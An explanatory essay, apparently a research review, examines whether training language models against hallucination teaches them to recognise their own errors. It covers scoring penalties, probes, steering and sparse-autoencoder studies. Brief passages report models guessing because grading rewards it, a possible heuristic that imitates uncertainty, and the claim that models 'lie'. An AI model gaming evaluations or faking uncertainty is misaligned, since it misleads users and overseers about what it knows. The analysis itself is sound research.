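# Does training a language model against hallucination teach it to recognise its own hallucinations?

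## Hallucination, confabulation and what happens inside a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer a factual question with a fluent but false statement, usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

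Saying that the model knows it made these dates up might mean only that it can produce the words "I don't know" in response to such a question. It might also mean that the model's internal computation differs between a date it has learned and a date it is inventing, and that this difference affects the answer. Developers train models to give fewer false answers, and some researchers argue that this training can produce the right words without the internal difference behind them.

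### Names for a made-up answer

A hallucination is a statement by a model that sounds plausible but is false or has no basis. Most of the research is about false answers to factual questions, which a grader can check against an answer key.

A model that lacks a fact can also abstain, by declining to answer ("I don't know"), or hedge, by giving an answer while expressing doubt ("I would guess 15 June"). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, sorts answers into correct ones, errors and abstentions, and compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A scoreboard that counts only correct answers would put the older model slightly ahead, although it made almost three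 times as many errors. These figures don't show why the newer model abstained where it did.

In medicine, confabulation means generating false memories without intending to deceive, as Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) define it in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. The 20 patients they studied felt strongly that they were right, resisted correction and acted on their false memories. Patients paralysed on one side of the body tried to get up and walk, and needed restraints to keep them from falling. The chapter *Confabulation* calls the symptom "honest lying" and distinguishes it from ordinary lying because there is typically no intent to deceive and "the patient is unaware of the falsehoods".

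A listener often cannot detect a confabulation either. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a 67-year-old patient who told her doctor that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor. Her story would sound ordinary to anyone who didn't know her age. Some patients also invent explanations for their confabulations. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. When asked how he then came to have four children, he said, incorrectly, that they were adopted.

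In language models, confabulation means filling a gap in knowledge with invented content, including invented accounts of the model's own reasoning, with no sign of awareness, though usage varies. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, apply the word to made-up facts about things unknown to the model, such as a disease that does not exist. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reserves it for unsupported answers that are arbitrary or change from one attempt to the next, as Kalai's three birthdays did.

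Some writers reject both terms. Scott Alexander, in the essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, compares the model to a pupil who fills in every blank on an exam because wrong answers aren't penalised. In his view, the model offers its best guess "while knowing that the chance it's right is very small". Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers "bullshitting", because "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true", and doubts that the output is connected to any internal representation. The disagreement is partly about what happens inside the model. Alexander's account requires some internal sign that the guess is unlikely to be right, while confabulation in the clinical sense requires the speaker to be unaware that the statement is false. Hallucination is the safer general term because it describes the statement and leaves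 open what happened inside the model.

### What training changes, and on what information

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

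The first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict existing text. The training program takes a passage and computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

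This calculation uses only the text. OpenAI points out that the statements in it carry no "true" or "false" labels, so the model gets examples of fluent language but none marked as invalid. A sentence with the wrong birthday changes the weights just as one with the right birthday does. The calculation doesn't use the model's own answers either, because the model isn't giving any at this stage.

Cleaning up the text would not be enough to prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the writing of statements with the sorting of them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort it by the probability that the model gives to each one: above a certain cut-off a statement counts as valid. Then

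error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Both terms are small in the case of birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Spelling follows patterns, so sorting is easy and a trained model rarely misspells. Birthdays follow none, and a model that never met the right date has no means of sorting it from the others. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The sorting is a device of the proof, and the mathematician carries it out from the outside, using output probabilities. It does not imply that the model contains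 a signal for "false".

Post-training is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Developers try to reduce hallucination at this stage, using two main methods.

To fine-tune a model on examples, developers collect questions and the answers they want, and the program adjusts the weights by the same rule as before, raising the probability of the wanted answer token by token. If one example pairs the question about Kalai's birthday with "I don't know", those words become more likely after that question, and probably after similar questions. The loss depends on the question and the target words. It doesn't reflect whether the model could have produced the right date, unless the developers tested the model beforehand and chose their examples to match the results.

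In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a grader, which can be a person, another model or a program with an answer key, scores each one. The training program then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This means the model can be penalised for its own false answers, though usually only through a single score for the whole answer.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L if it answers, so answering gives a better expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than abstaining.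 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this arithmetic to explain why hallucinations persist, since most of the popular tests that developers use to choose between models give no credit for abstaining. They propose that tests state the penalty in the question itself, because a model has no access to the scoring rules when it answers unless they are in the question.

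The arithmetic shows which behaviour would earn the most, but it does not give the model p. A lucky guess and a well-learned date both earn 1, and the grader cannot tell from a single answer which one it is scoring.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model computes new numbers, called activations, for each text it processes. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. In the version of Llama 3 that Ardoin and colleagues studied, each list holds 4,096 numbers. An internal representation is a pattern in these activations that carries information about something, such as whether a name is familiar.

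To look for such a pattern, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Suppose, as a toy example, that each list of activations held only two numbers. A researcher asks the model many questions, marks the answers true or false against a key, and records the activations just before each answer begins. The activations average (2.5, 1.5) before true answers and (1.5, 2.5) before false ones. The difference between these averages is (1, −1), a direction in which the first number rises and the second falls. The simplest probe measures how far an activation lies in that direction, which here means subtracting the second number from the first. The researcher then tests the probe on five answers not used to build it.

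| Answer | Activations | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 0) | 4 |
| True | (3, 1) | 2 |
| False | (2, 2) | 0 |
| True | (1, 3) | −2 |
| False | (0, 4) | −4 |

The probe isn't perfect, since one false answer scores higher than one true answer. The usual measure of its success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores above a randomly chosen false one. Three true and two false answers make six pairs, and the true answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score in the table wouldn't change it.

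Real probes work on thousands of numbers at once, so they can easily learn accidental patterns in their training examples, and testing them on new answers is essential. A probe may also detect something other than truth. If all the true answers concern famous people and all the false ones concern invented people, a probe that detects familiar names will score very well.

### Information that is present and information that is used

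A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about an answer, but not that the model uses it. Researchers build the probe using an answer key that the model does not have when it answers. The probe is also separate from the model, so its output does not affect the text the model generates.

In the toy case, suppose the next layer only adds the two activations. The sum is 4 for all five answers in the table, so everything the model does after that point is identical for each. The probe subtracts the activations and separates true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.83, but the information it uses has no effect on what the model writes. A real layer also responds to some directions in its input and hardly at all to others, and a probe doesn't show which kind of direction it has found.

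To test whether a model uses a direction in its activations, researchers have to intervene by steering, which means adding or subtracting that direction while the model is running and seeing whether its behaviour changes. For the second answer in the table, with activations (3, 1), subtracting the direction (1, −1) twice gives (1, 3), and the probe score falls from 2 to −2. If later layers use the difference between the two numbers to decide whether to answer, the model may now abstain on a question it would have answered. If they use only the sum, the text stays the same no matter how many times the direction is subtracted.

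Ardoin and colleagues asked Llama 3 for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", a disease they had invented. Without intervention, the model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. They then shifted the activations at the fourteenth layer along a direction they had extracted. Shifting them one way made the model reply that there was no such disorder, and shifting them the other way made it produce a different list of invented symptoms.

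A change of this kind is better evidence than any probe score that the model uses the direction, because the text can change only if later parts of the model respond to it. It doesn't prove that the model relies on the direction in ordinary operation. The researcher chooses the size of the push, which can move the activations well outside their normal range, and Ardoin and colleagues found that large pushes can make the output incoherent.

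## The argument that better outputs need not mean better recognition

A model that gives fewer false answers after training may have learned to recognise its errors, or it may have learned to avoid the kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Counting false answers cannot show which it learned. To find out, researchers need a definition of recognition that they can test experimentally.

### Four tests of recognition

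The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a language model "internally distinguishes between true claims and false claims" and uses the distinction in deciding what to write. In their account, an internal state counts as belief-like if it is accurate, coheres with the model's other belief-like states, works uniformly across subjects and plays a part in producing the output. All four requirements come in degrees. Recognising one's own hallucinations is a narrower ability, since it concerns only the model's own answers, and four similar tests suit it:

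1. An outside probe can read the signal. A classifier that receives only the model's activations can separate its false answers from its true ones.
2. Altering the signal changes behaviour. If a researcher steers the activations towards "wrong", the model abstains or hedges more often.
3. The model can report the signal. Its statements about how sure it is follow the signal up and down.
4. The signal holds for topics and kinds of error that the training did not cover.

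Fine-tuning can teach a model to say "I may be wrong" in response to any question, so those words alone are weak evidence that the model is reporting the signal. Better evidence would be that the model's stated confidence falls when a researcher strengthens the signal by steering, and rises when the researcher weakens it.

The test on new topics and new kinds of error guards against a probe that succeeds for reasons that have little to do with the model it reads. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a classifier can predict many of its errors from the subject of the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call this question-awareness. They contrast it with self-awareness, which uses information about the model, such as whether it has learned the fact in question. On these grounds they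 criticise SelfAware, a dataset meant to measure whether models know what they don't know. One of its "unanswerable" questions is "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is the same whatever a model knows, so a model can assign it by understanding the question, without any self-knowledge.

Seo and colleagues tested how well a classifier could predict, from the question alone, whether the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 would answer correctly. They trained the classifier on the output of sBERT, a program with 22.7 million weights that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Earlier studies had reported scores above 0.80 for classifiers that did read a model's activations, and much of that success may have come from information in the questions.

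### Three possible outcomes of training

Suppose developers train a model against hallucination and its false answers fall by half. Training may have changed what the model says without connecting it to any internal signal of being wrong (an output-only change). It may have connected the answers to a signal the model already had (rerouting). Or it may have created a new signal (a new representation).

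In the toy case, the next layer only added the two activations. Rerouting would adjust that layer to respond to the difference between them. With an output-only change, the layer would still not respond to the difference, and the model would abstain for another reason, such as the question being about a minor politician. The model would need a new representation if the activations for true and false answers had been mixed together from the start.

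| Outcome | Signal before training | Signal after training | Effect of altering the signal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only change | Absent, or present but unused | As before | Abstentions stay the same |
| Rerouting | Present but unused | Present and used | Abstentions change |
| New representation | Absent | Present and used | Abstentions change |

Rerouting and a new representation look alike once training has ended, so a researcher has to compare the same model before and after training to tell them apart. Training could also produce rerouting for some topics and a new representation for others.

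Tests on a finished model can still provide hints. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models about 791,060 little-known facts from the Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English, eight times each. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of its answers were right. Llama 3.1 abstained on 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic but only 5.0% in English. Yet a probe on Llama's activations separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.95. The probe's sample contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts in each language, so detecting the language could not have helped it.

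Llama's abstentions must therefore depend on something besides the information the probe reads. An output-only change would explain the gap if fine-tuning had tied the words "I don't know" more closely to Arabic questions than to English ones. A partial rerouting would also explain it if the cut-off were much stricter in one language than in the other. Only steering could distinguish between these two explanations.

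### The premises

The argument that training can reduce false answers without producing recognition has four premises:

1. The reward scores outputs.
2. Many internal arrangements give nearly the same outputs.
3. Training favours whichever arrangement is easiest to reach.
4. Recognition needs a signal that separates the model's failures from its successes.

If all four hold, a fall in false outputs does not show that the model recognises them.

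The argument has no standard statement in the literature. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) come closest in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, where they write that "the model cannot be aligned to report errors it cannot internally represent". They infer this from an experiment in which models that had learned to confess to deliberate violations did not confess to hallucinations. They also warn that a model might imitate uncertainty with a simple heuristic, such as hedging whenever a question names something rare.

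The reward scores only outputs, so two models that give the same answers get the same score, whatever happens inside them. Kalai and colleagues also define their goal for post-training, behavioural calibration, by outputs. It requires a model to give the most useful answer in which its confidence meets the threshold set by the question. An auditor can check this by comparing rates of correct and false answers at different thresholds, without examining the activations. But training adjusts weights throughout the model, and any of those adjustments might create an internal signal of hallucination or connect an existing one to the model's answers.

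Systems that work differently inside can produce similar outputs. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system made of a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Because it would never hallucinate, it would have no signal for a false answer, although a failed search of the database would be a good sign of missing knowledge.

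A procedure built around a model can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer each question in SimpleQA twice. The model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the procedure abstained if they did not. False answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, and correct ones from 49% to 42%. Disagreement between the two answers is a real sign of uncertainty, but the procedure finds it by comparing answers rather than from any single one.

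The premise that training favours the easiest arrangement is the least secure, though it has a plausible mechanism. Training changes the weights in small steps that raise the score, so the model is more likely to start using a feature that already stands out in the activations and predicts errors on many questions than a faint one.

Seo and colleagues observed something similar on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. A small neural network that read Llama 3's activations predicted Llama 3's errors with an AUROC of 0.89. A simpler predictor reached 0.69 using only Llama's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its top choices for the first token after an instruction to answer in one word. When the researchers rearranged the data so that no subject appeared in both the training and test questions, the network's AUROC fell to 0.70, while the confidence predictor's rose slightly,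 to 0.73. The AUROC of the sBERT classifier, which used only the questions, fell from 0.83 to 0.58.

The network had evidently learned a good deal about which subjects Llama was bad at, which was useless on new subjects. It had also learned something else, since 0.70 is well above what the questions alone could provide. This was a classifier attached to Llama and not Llama's own training, so the result makes the premise more believable without proving it. The premise also implies that if the most prominent feature in a model's activations happens to be a good signal of ignorance, the easiest solution is to use that feature. The result is rerouting, which the premise's supporters may not want.

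The remaining premise, that recognition needs a signal of failure, follows from the definition of recognition. Someone who only wants a model to invent fewer birthdays may reasonably not care whether it meets that definition. The definition matters when the questions change, because a rule that fits the training questions does not protect against other kinds of error.

### A worked example

In the earlier scoring scheme, an error loses L points. If L is 3, one error cancels three correct answers, so answering is worthwhile only above the 75% threshold, where correct answers outnumber errors by more than three to one.

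In a hypothetical test, a model is given 100 questions, 50 about famous subjects and 50 about obscure ones. If it answers them all, it gets 45 of the famous ones and 10 of the obscure ones right. With L = 3, it scores 55 − 3 × 45 = −80. A perfect recogniser would give the same 55 correct answers and abstain on the other 45 questions, for a score of 55. A model that followed the crude rule "abstain on obscure subjects" would give 45 correct answers and 5 false ones, for a score of 45 − 3 × 5 = 30.

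| Policy | Correct | False | Abstained | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 10 | −80 | −350 |
| Abstain on obscure subjects | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Perfect recogniser | 55 | 0 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

With L = 3, a model can gain at most 135 points over answering everything. The crude rule gains 110 of them, or 81%, and cuts false answers from 45 to 5. A model that follows this rule does not recognise any individual error. It still gives the five false answers about famous subjects, and on obscure subjects it withholds ten correct answers along with the forty false ones.

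The column for L = 0 represents ordinary grading, in which an error is penalised no more than an abstention. A perfect recogniser and a model that guesses at everything both score 55 there, so ordinary grading does not reward recognition. A real model that abstains when unsure would do worse than the guesser, because some of the guesses it withheld would have been right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers. Of the ten influential tests they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know".

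Models developed under such grading are likely to answer too often when errors are heavily penalised. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 did so, even though the questions stated the scoring scheme. With thresholds equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The crude rule would also score well on more refined measures than the number of false answers. Suppose the model states a confidence of 90% for every famous subject and 20% for every obscure one. Its calibration is perfect, because those are the rates at which it is right. It would also satisfy behavioural calibration if it answered about famous subjects whenever the threshold was below 90% and about obscure ones only when it was below 20%. Its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence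 than a random false one, counting ties as half, is 0.85, because 45 of the 55 correct answers concern famous subjects and 40 of the 45 false answers concern obscure ones. But within either group the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because every answer gets the same confidence.

A real model shows the same ambiguity. Kalai and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, and it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. When the question made clear that wrong guesses would not be penalised, the model abstained on 1.5%, and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. About 43% of its original answers were correct, compared with only about 9% of the additional ones, so its abstentions clearly weren't random. But the crude rule also produces abstentions on the questions where the model does worst, so figures like these cannot show whether GPT-5-mini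 was responding to its own knowledge or to the kind of question.

Rules based on the question can work well in practice. Aijaz and colleagues used the list of facts that one model did not know to predict what a model from a different developer would not know. Between 76% and 99% of the predictions were correct, and making them did not require querying the second model. Predicting "unknown" for every fact would also have scored well, because most of the facts were unknown to every model, but the list did 4 to 22 percentage points better. Which facts a model does not know depends heavily on which facts are rare in the text that all developers use.

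Such a rule works less well when a model can answer some questions on a subject but not others. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a question in Māori to explain why it may be easier for a small model to know its limits. If a small model never learned the language, it can decline every time, but a larger model with partial knowledge of it has to work out how confident to be. The small model needs only a rule about the topic, because it would get every such question wrong. The same rule would make the model that knows some Māori withhold correct answers, and to do better it needs a signal that varies from question to question.

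### "Need not" and "cannot"

The argument has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that training against hallucination need not produce recognition, so a fall in false answers is not enough to show that the model recognises its hallucinations. This requires only one alternative arrangement that would produce much the same fall, and the crude rule is one. The weak version doesn't depend on training favouring the easiest arrangement. That premise affects how often training changes only the outputs, but as long as such changes are possible, better outputs don't establish recognition.

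The four premises do not support the strong version of the argument, that training of this kind cannot produce recognition. Herrmann and Levinstein identify the missing step in a related argument, that a language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. In their view, this infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Humans are partly the product of a process that maximises reproductive fitness, yet they track the truth in some areas because doing so improved fitness. Similarly, rewarding a model for its outputs does not determine how it earns the reward, and it might do so partly by using a signal of its own errors.

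The strong version follows only if the activations contain no usable signal of error and training cannot form one. The sentence from Yona and colleagues is a conditional and leaves both questions open. The conditional itself is nearly certain. A model computes its answer from its activations, so if these don't differ in any way between its correct and false answers, nothing computed from them can differ either. But training changes the activations as well as what the model does with them, so a signal that is absent now may be present after more training.

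The strong version is more believable for some errors than for others. If the training text repeats a false birthday as often and as consistently as a true one, the model may store both in the same way, and it is hard to see how further training could teach it to tell them apart without supplying the right date. But if a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no stored date for it, and further training could in principle use that difference.

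### Why training might produce recognition anyway

The main objection to the argument is that the reward favours recognising errors even more than it favours the crude rule. The crude rule scores 25 points less than the perfect recogniser. It loses fifteen of them by giving five false answers about famous subjects and ten by withholding correct answers about obscure ones. A model that recognised its errors would score higher, and training raises the score wherever it can.

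Adjustments that ignore individual answers can't improve the crude rule either. Answering a question about a famous subject gains 0.6 points on average, so abstaining on a few of these at random would lower the score. So would answering a few questions about obscure subjects at random, since each answer loses 2.2 points on average. The model can then score higher only by using information that separates correct from false answers within a group. Whatever was easiest to learn at first, long training would keep rewarding any small change that uses such information.

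Raising the penalty for an error, L, increases the reward for recognition. The perfect recogniser outscores the crude rule by 10 + 5L points, which is 15 points when L = 1 and 55 when L = 9. The drawback of a heavy penalty is that at L = 9 the crude rule scores 0, the same as a model that abstains on everything.

There is good evidence that a useful signal is often available to training. Fame predicts failure much less well on real questions than in the worked example. Aijaz and colleagues found that an article's popularity separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of at most 0.60, while probes on the activations of three models, recorded before the answer began, reached between 0.89 and 0.95. Popularity may do better on a wider range of questions, since the models did not know most of the facts in this collection, even among the most popular. Still, a training process that looked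 for the best available predictor of failure on these questions would find it in the model's activations rather than in the subject's fame. The ParaRel results also support this, since Llama's activations kept some predictive value on subjects new to the classifier.

How much reward a signal brings depends on how well it separates false answers from correct ones. Answering is worthwhile only when correct answers outnumber false ones by more than three to one. Among famous subjects the ratio is nine to one, so for abstaining on flagged answers to be worthwhile, the signal must flag false answers at more than three times the rate of correct ones. Among obscure subjects the ratio is one to four, so for answering to be worthwhile, the signal must leave correct answers unflagged at more than twelve times the rate of false ones.

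Suppose a signal marks 80% of false answers and 20% of correct ones as suspicious, in both groups, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.8. If the model withholds the marked answers on famous subjects, it avoids four of the five errors, saving 12 points, but loses nine correct answers, for a net gain of 3. On obscure subjects, eight correct and eight false answers would remain unmarked. Giving them would score −16, so the model does better to keep abstaining on all obscure subjects. The signal therefore recovers 3 of the missing 25 points. If the model used the signal alone and ignored fame, it would give 44 correct and 9 false answers and score 17, so a fairly good detector of individual errors can score less than the crude rule, which earns 30 points without detecting any.

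A sharper signal that marked 95% of false answers and 5% of correct ones would gain 12 points on famous subjects and 3.5 on obscure ones, or 15.5 of the 25. A graded signal would also do somewhat better than these yes-or-no versions, because training could set a different cut-off for each group.

The objection is therefore strong only where a model has a clear signal. It is a good reason to reject the strong version as a general claim, and to expect rerouting wherever pretraining has left a signal as clear as the one Aijaz and colleagues detected. But their probes had an easier task than the one in the worked example. They separated facts that a model usually gets right from facts that it got wrong in all eight attempts, whereas the worked example requires picking out the five false answers among fifty about famous subjects. Whether training is likely to push a model beyond the crude rule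 depends on how much information its activations contain about individual answers before it is trained to abstain.

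## Signals of knowing and not knowing that pretraining already leaves

Rerouting needs a signal that exists before developers train a model to abstain. A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, is the place to look for one.

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters to answer questions and then give the probability that their answers were true. The larger models' probabilities were fairly well calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated on them.

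Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared models' answers with those of probes trained on the models' activations. On CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, the open model GPT-J judged 50.4% of claims correctly, about chance, while its probe reached 71.0%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was less than one percentage point. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure, and confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, although some researchers had taken such gaps as a sign that models "lie". The probe also had an advantage because it had learned from many labelled examples, while the model had seen none. When the smaller GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned on correct answers, it beat its probe on two of the three datasets.

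These studies showed that models contain information about their own errors, but not where that information is or whether it affects what a model writes.

### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the information in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

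x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction in the dictionary, each a is the strength of that direction in this particular text, and b is a constant. Training the autoencoder minimises

‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of strengths that are not zero)

The first term keeps the sum close to the real activations, and the second makes it use as few directions as possible. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, then often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers build the dictionary without labels, so unlike a probe it can't be fitted to the distinction they hope to find. They use labels only afterwards, when they search the finished dictionary for useful latents.

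Ferrando and colleagues labelled their data by asking Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They concede that some labels will be wrong, because a model can correctly guess a fact about an entity that was not in its training text.

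They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. A latent's score for detecting unknown entities is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do, so a latent active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85. The researchers calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by its lowest score. A latent that scores 0.6 on all four types therefore ranks above one that scores 0.2 on cities and 0.9 on the other three, because the latter has probably picked up something peculiar to players, films and songs. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

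The best latents were in the middle layers. One fired on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, and the latents for unknown entities fired more often on these.

### From the base model to the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base model and chose the latents using that model too. In their main experiment, they applied the resulting directions to the chat model, which Google had fine-tuned, partly on examples that encourage it to abstain. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the version with about 2 billion weights. Without intervention, it abstained on some of them. Adding the unknown-entity direction to its activations made it abstain on nearly all, while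 adding the known-entity direction made it abstain slightly less often than it did without intervention. In one example, the chat model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the researchers added the known-entity direction.

The pushes were large, about twice the usual size of the activations at those layers, so on their own they show only that the chat model can respond to the direction. A second intervention gets closer to ordinary operation. The researchers removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, by changing every row w of the matrices that write to the activations:

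new w = w − (w · d)d

where d has length 1. In the two-number toy case, removing the direction (1, −1) from (3, 1) leaves (2, 2). The sum is still 4, but the difference that the probe read has gone. After this change no layer of Gemma 2 could write anything along the direction, and the model abstained much less often on unknown entities. It had evidently been relying on the direction, or on something that shares it, without anyone pushing.

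This is the best evidence for rerouting among the studies of pretrained signals. Fine-tuning taught the model to abstain, but the direction that drives abstention comes from a dictionary built on the base model. If fine-tuning had tied "I don't know" only to the type of question, removing the direction would have made little difference. If it had formed a new representation, a search of the base model should not have found it.

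Pretraining had probably given the unknown-entity direction a role in recalling facts before fine-tuning gave it another in deciding whether to answer. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact about a person, attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, fetch it from the last token of the name. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and that adding the unknown-entity direction reduces their attention even to a known name. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1.

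The researchers also asked Gemma 2 questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Adding the unknown-entity direction for a known name reduced the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and adding the known-entity direction for an unknown name increased it slightly. But even without intervention, the model leaned towards "yes" for names it did not know. The signal therefore influences what the model reports about its knowledge somewhat, but not nearly enough to make the report reliable.

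Recognising a name is also easier than recognising an error. It resembles the crude rule "abstain on obscure subjects", but improves on it by depending on what is obscure to this model rather than on general fame. Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for a latent that distinguishes a chat model's correct answers from its false ones. The best one in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on sentences about undisclosed information, such as one reporting that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

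In the worked example with a penalty of 3, a signal had to flag false answers more than three times as often as correct ones to be worth using on famous subjects. A yes-or-no signal with an AUROC of 0.73 and equal error rates on false and correct answers would flag 73% of false answers and 27% of correct ones. That ratio of 2.7 is below three, so the signal would add nothing to the crude rule, though a graded signal with the same AUROC might.

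### A default of not answering

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed chat model, has a comparable mechanism with the default reversed. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers broke down the model's internal computation into features, which are much like latents, and traced how some features activate or suppress others.

Researchers found a pathway in Claude that is on by default and leads it to state that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities activate and suppress this pathway, and Claude answers. When the question is about an unfamiliar name, "Michael Batkin", the pathway stays on and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, Claude fairly consistently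 answered that Batkin plays chess.

In this arrangement the model abstains unless it detects something familiar, so it doesn't have to detect that it lacks a fact. This is a simple solution for training to reach, because familiar names leave many traces in a model and the number of unfamiliar names is unlimited. Its weakness is that a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question.

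The study covers a model after post-training, so it can't show when the features for known entities formed. Given the Gemma results, the most likely explanation is that pretraining formed them and post-training built the default around them. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort. The results are detailed case studies and don't include an error rate over thousands of questions.

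### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied false answers instead of unfamiliar names. They wanted to know whether a few of a model's neurons behave differently when it is giving a false answer. Neurons are simple units, thousands in each layer, that each add a fixed direction to the activations with varying strength. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model in the study, has 348,160 of them.

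They had each model answer questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without abstaining. This removes answers that are right or wrong by luck. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the words in each response that contained the actual answer, so that the "The answer is" around them would not blur the result. For each neuron they then calculated its share of the output of its part of the layer:

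contribution of neuron j = ‖what neuron j adds‖ / ‖what all the neurons add together‖

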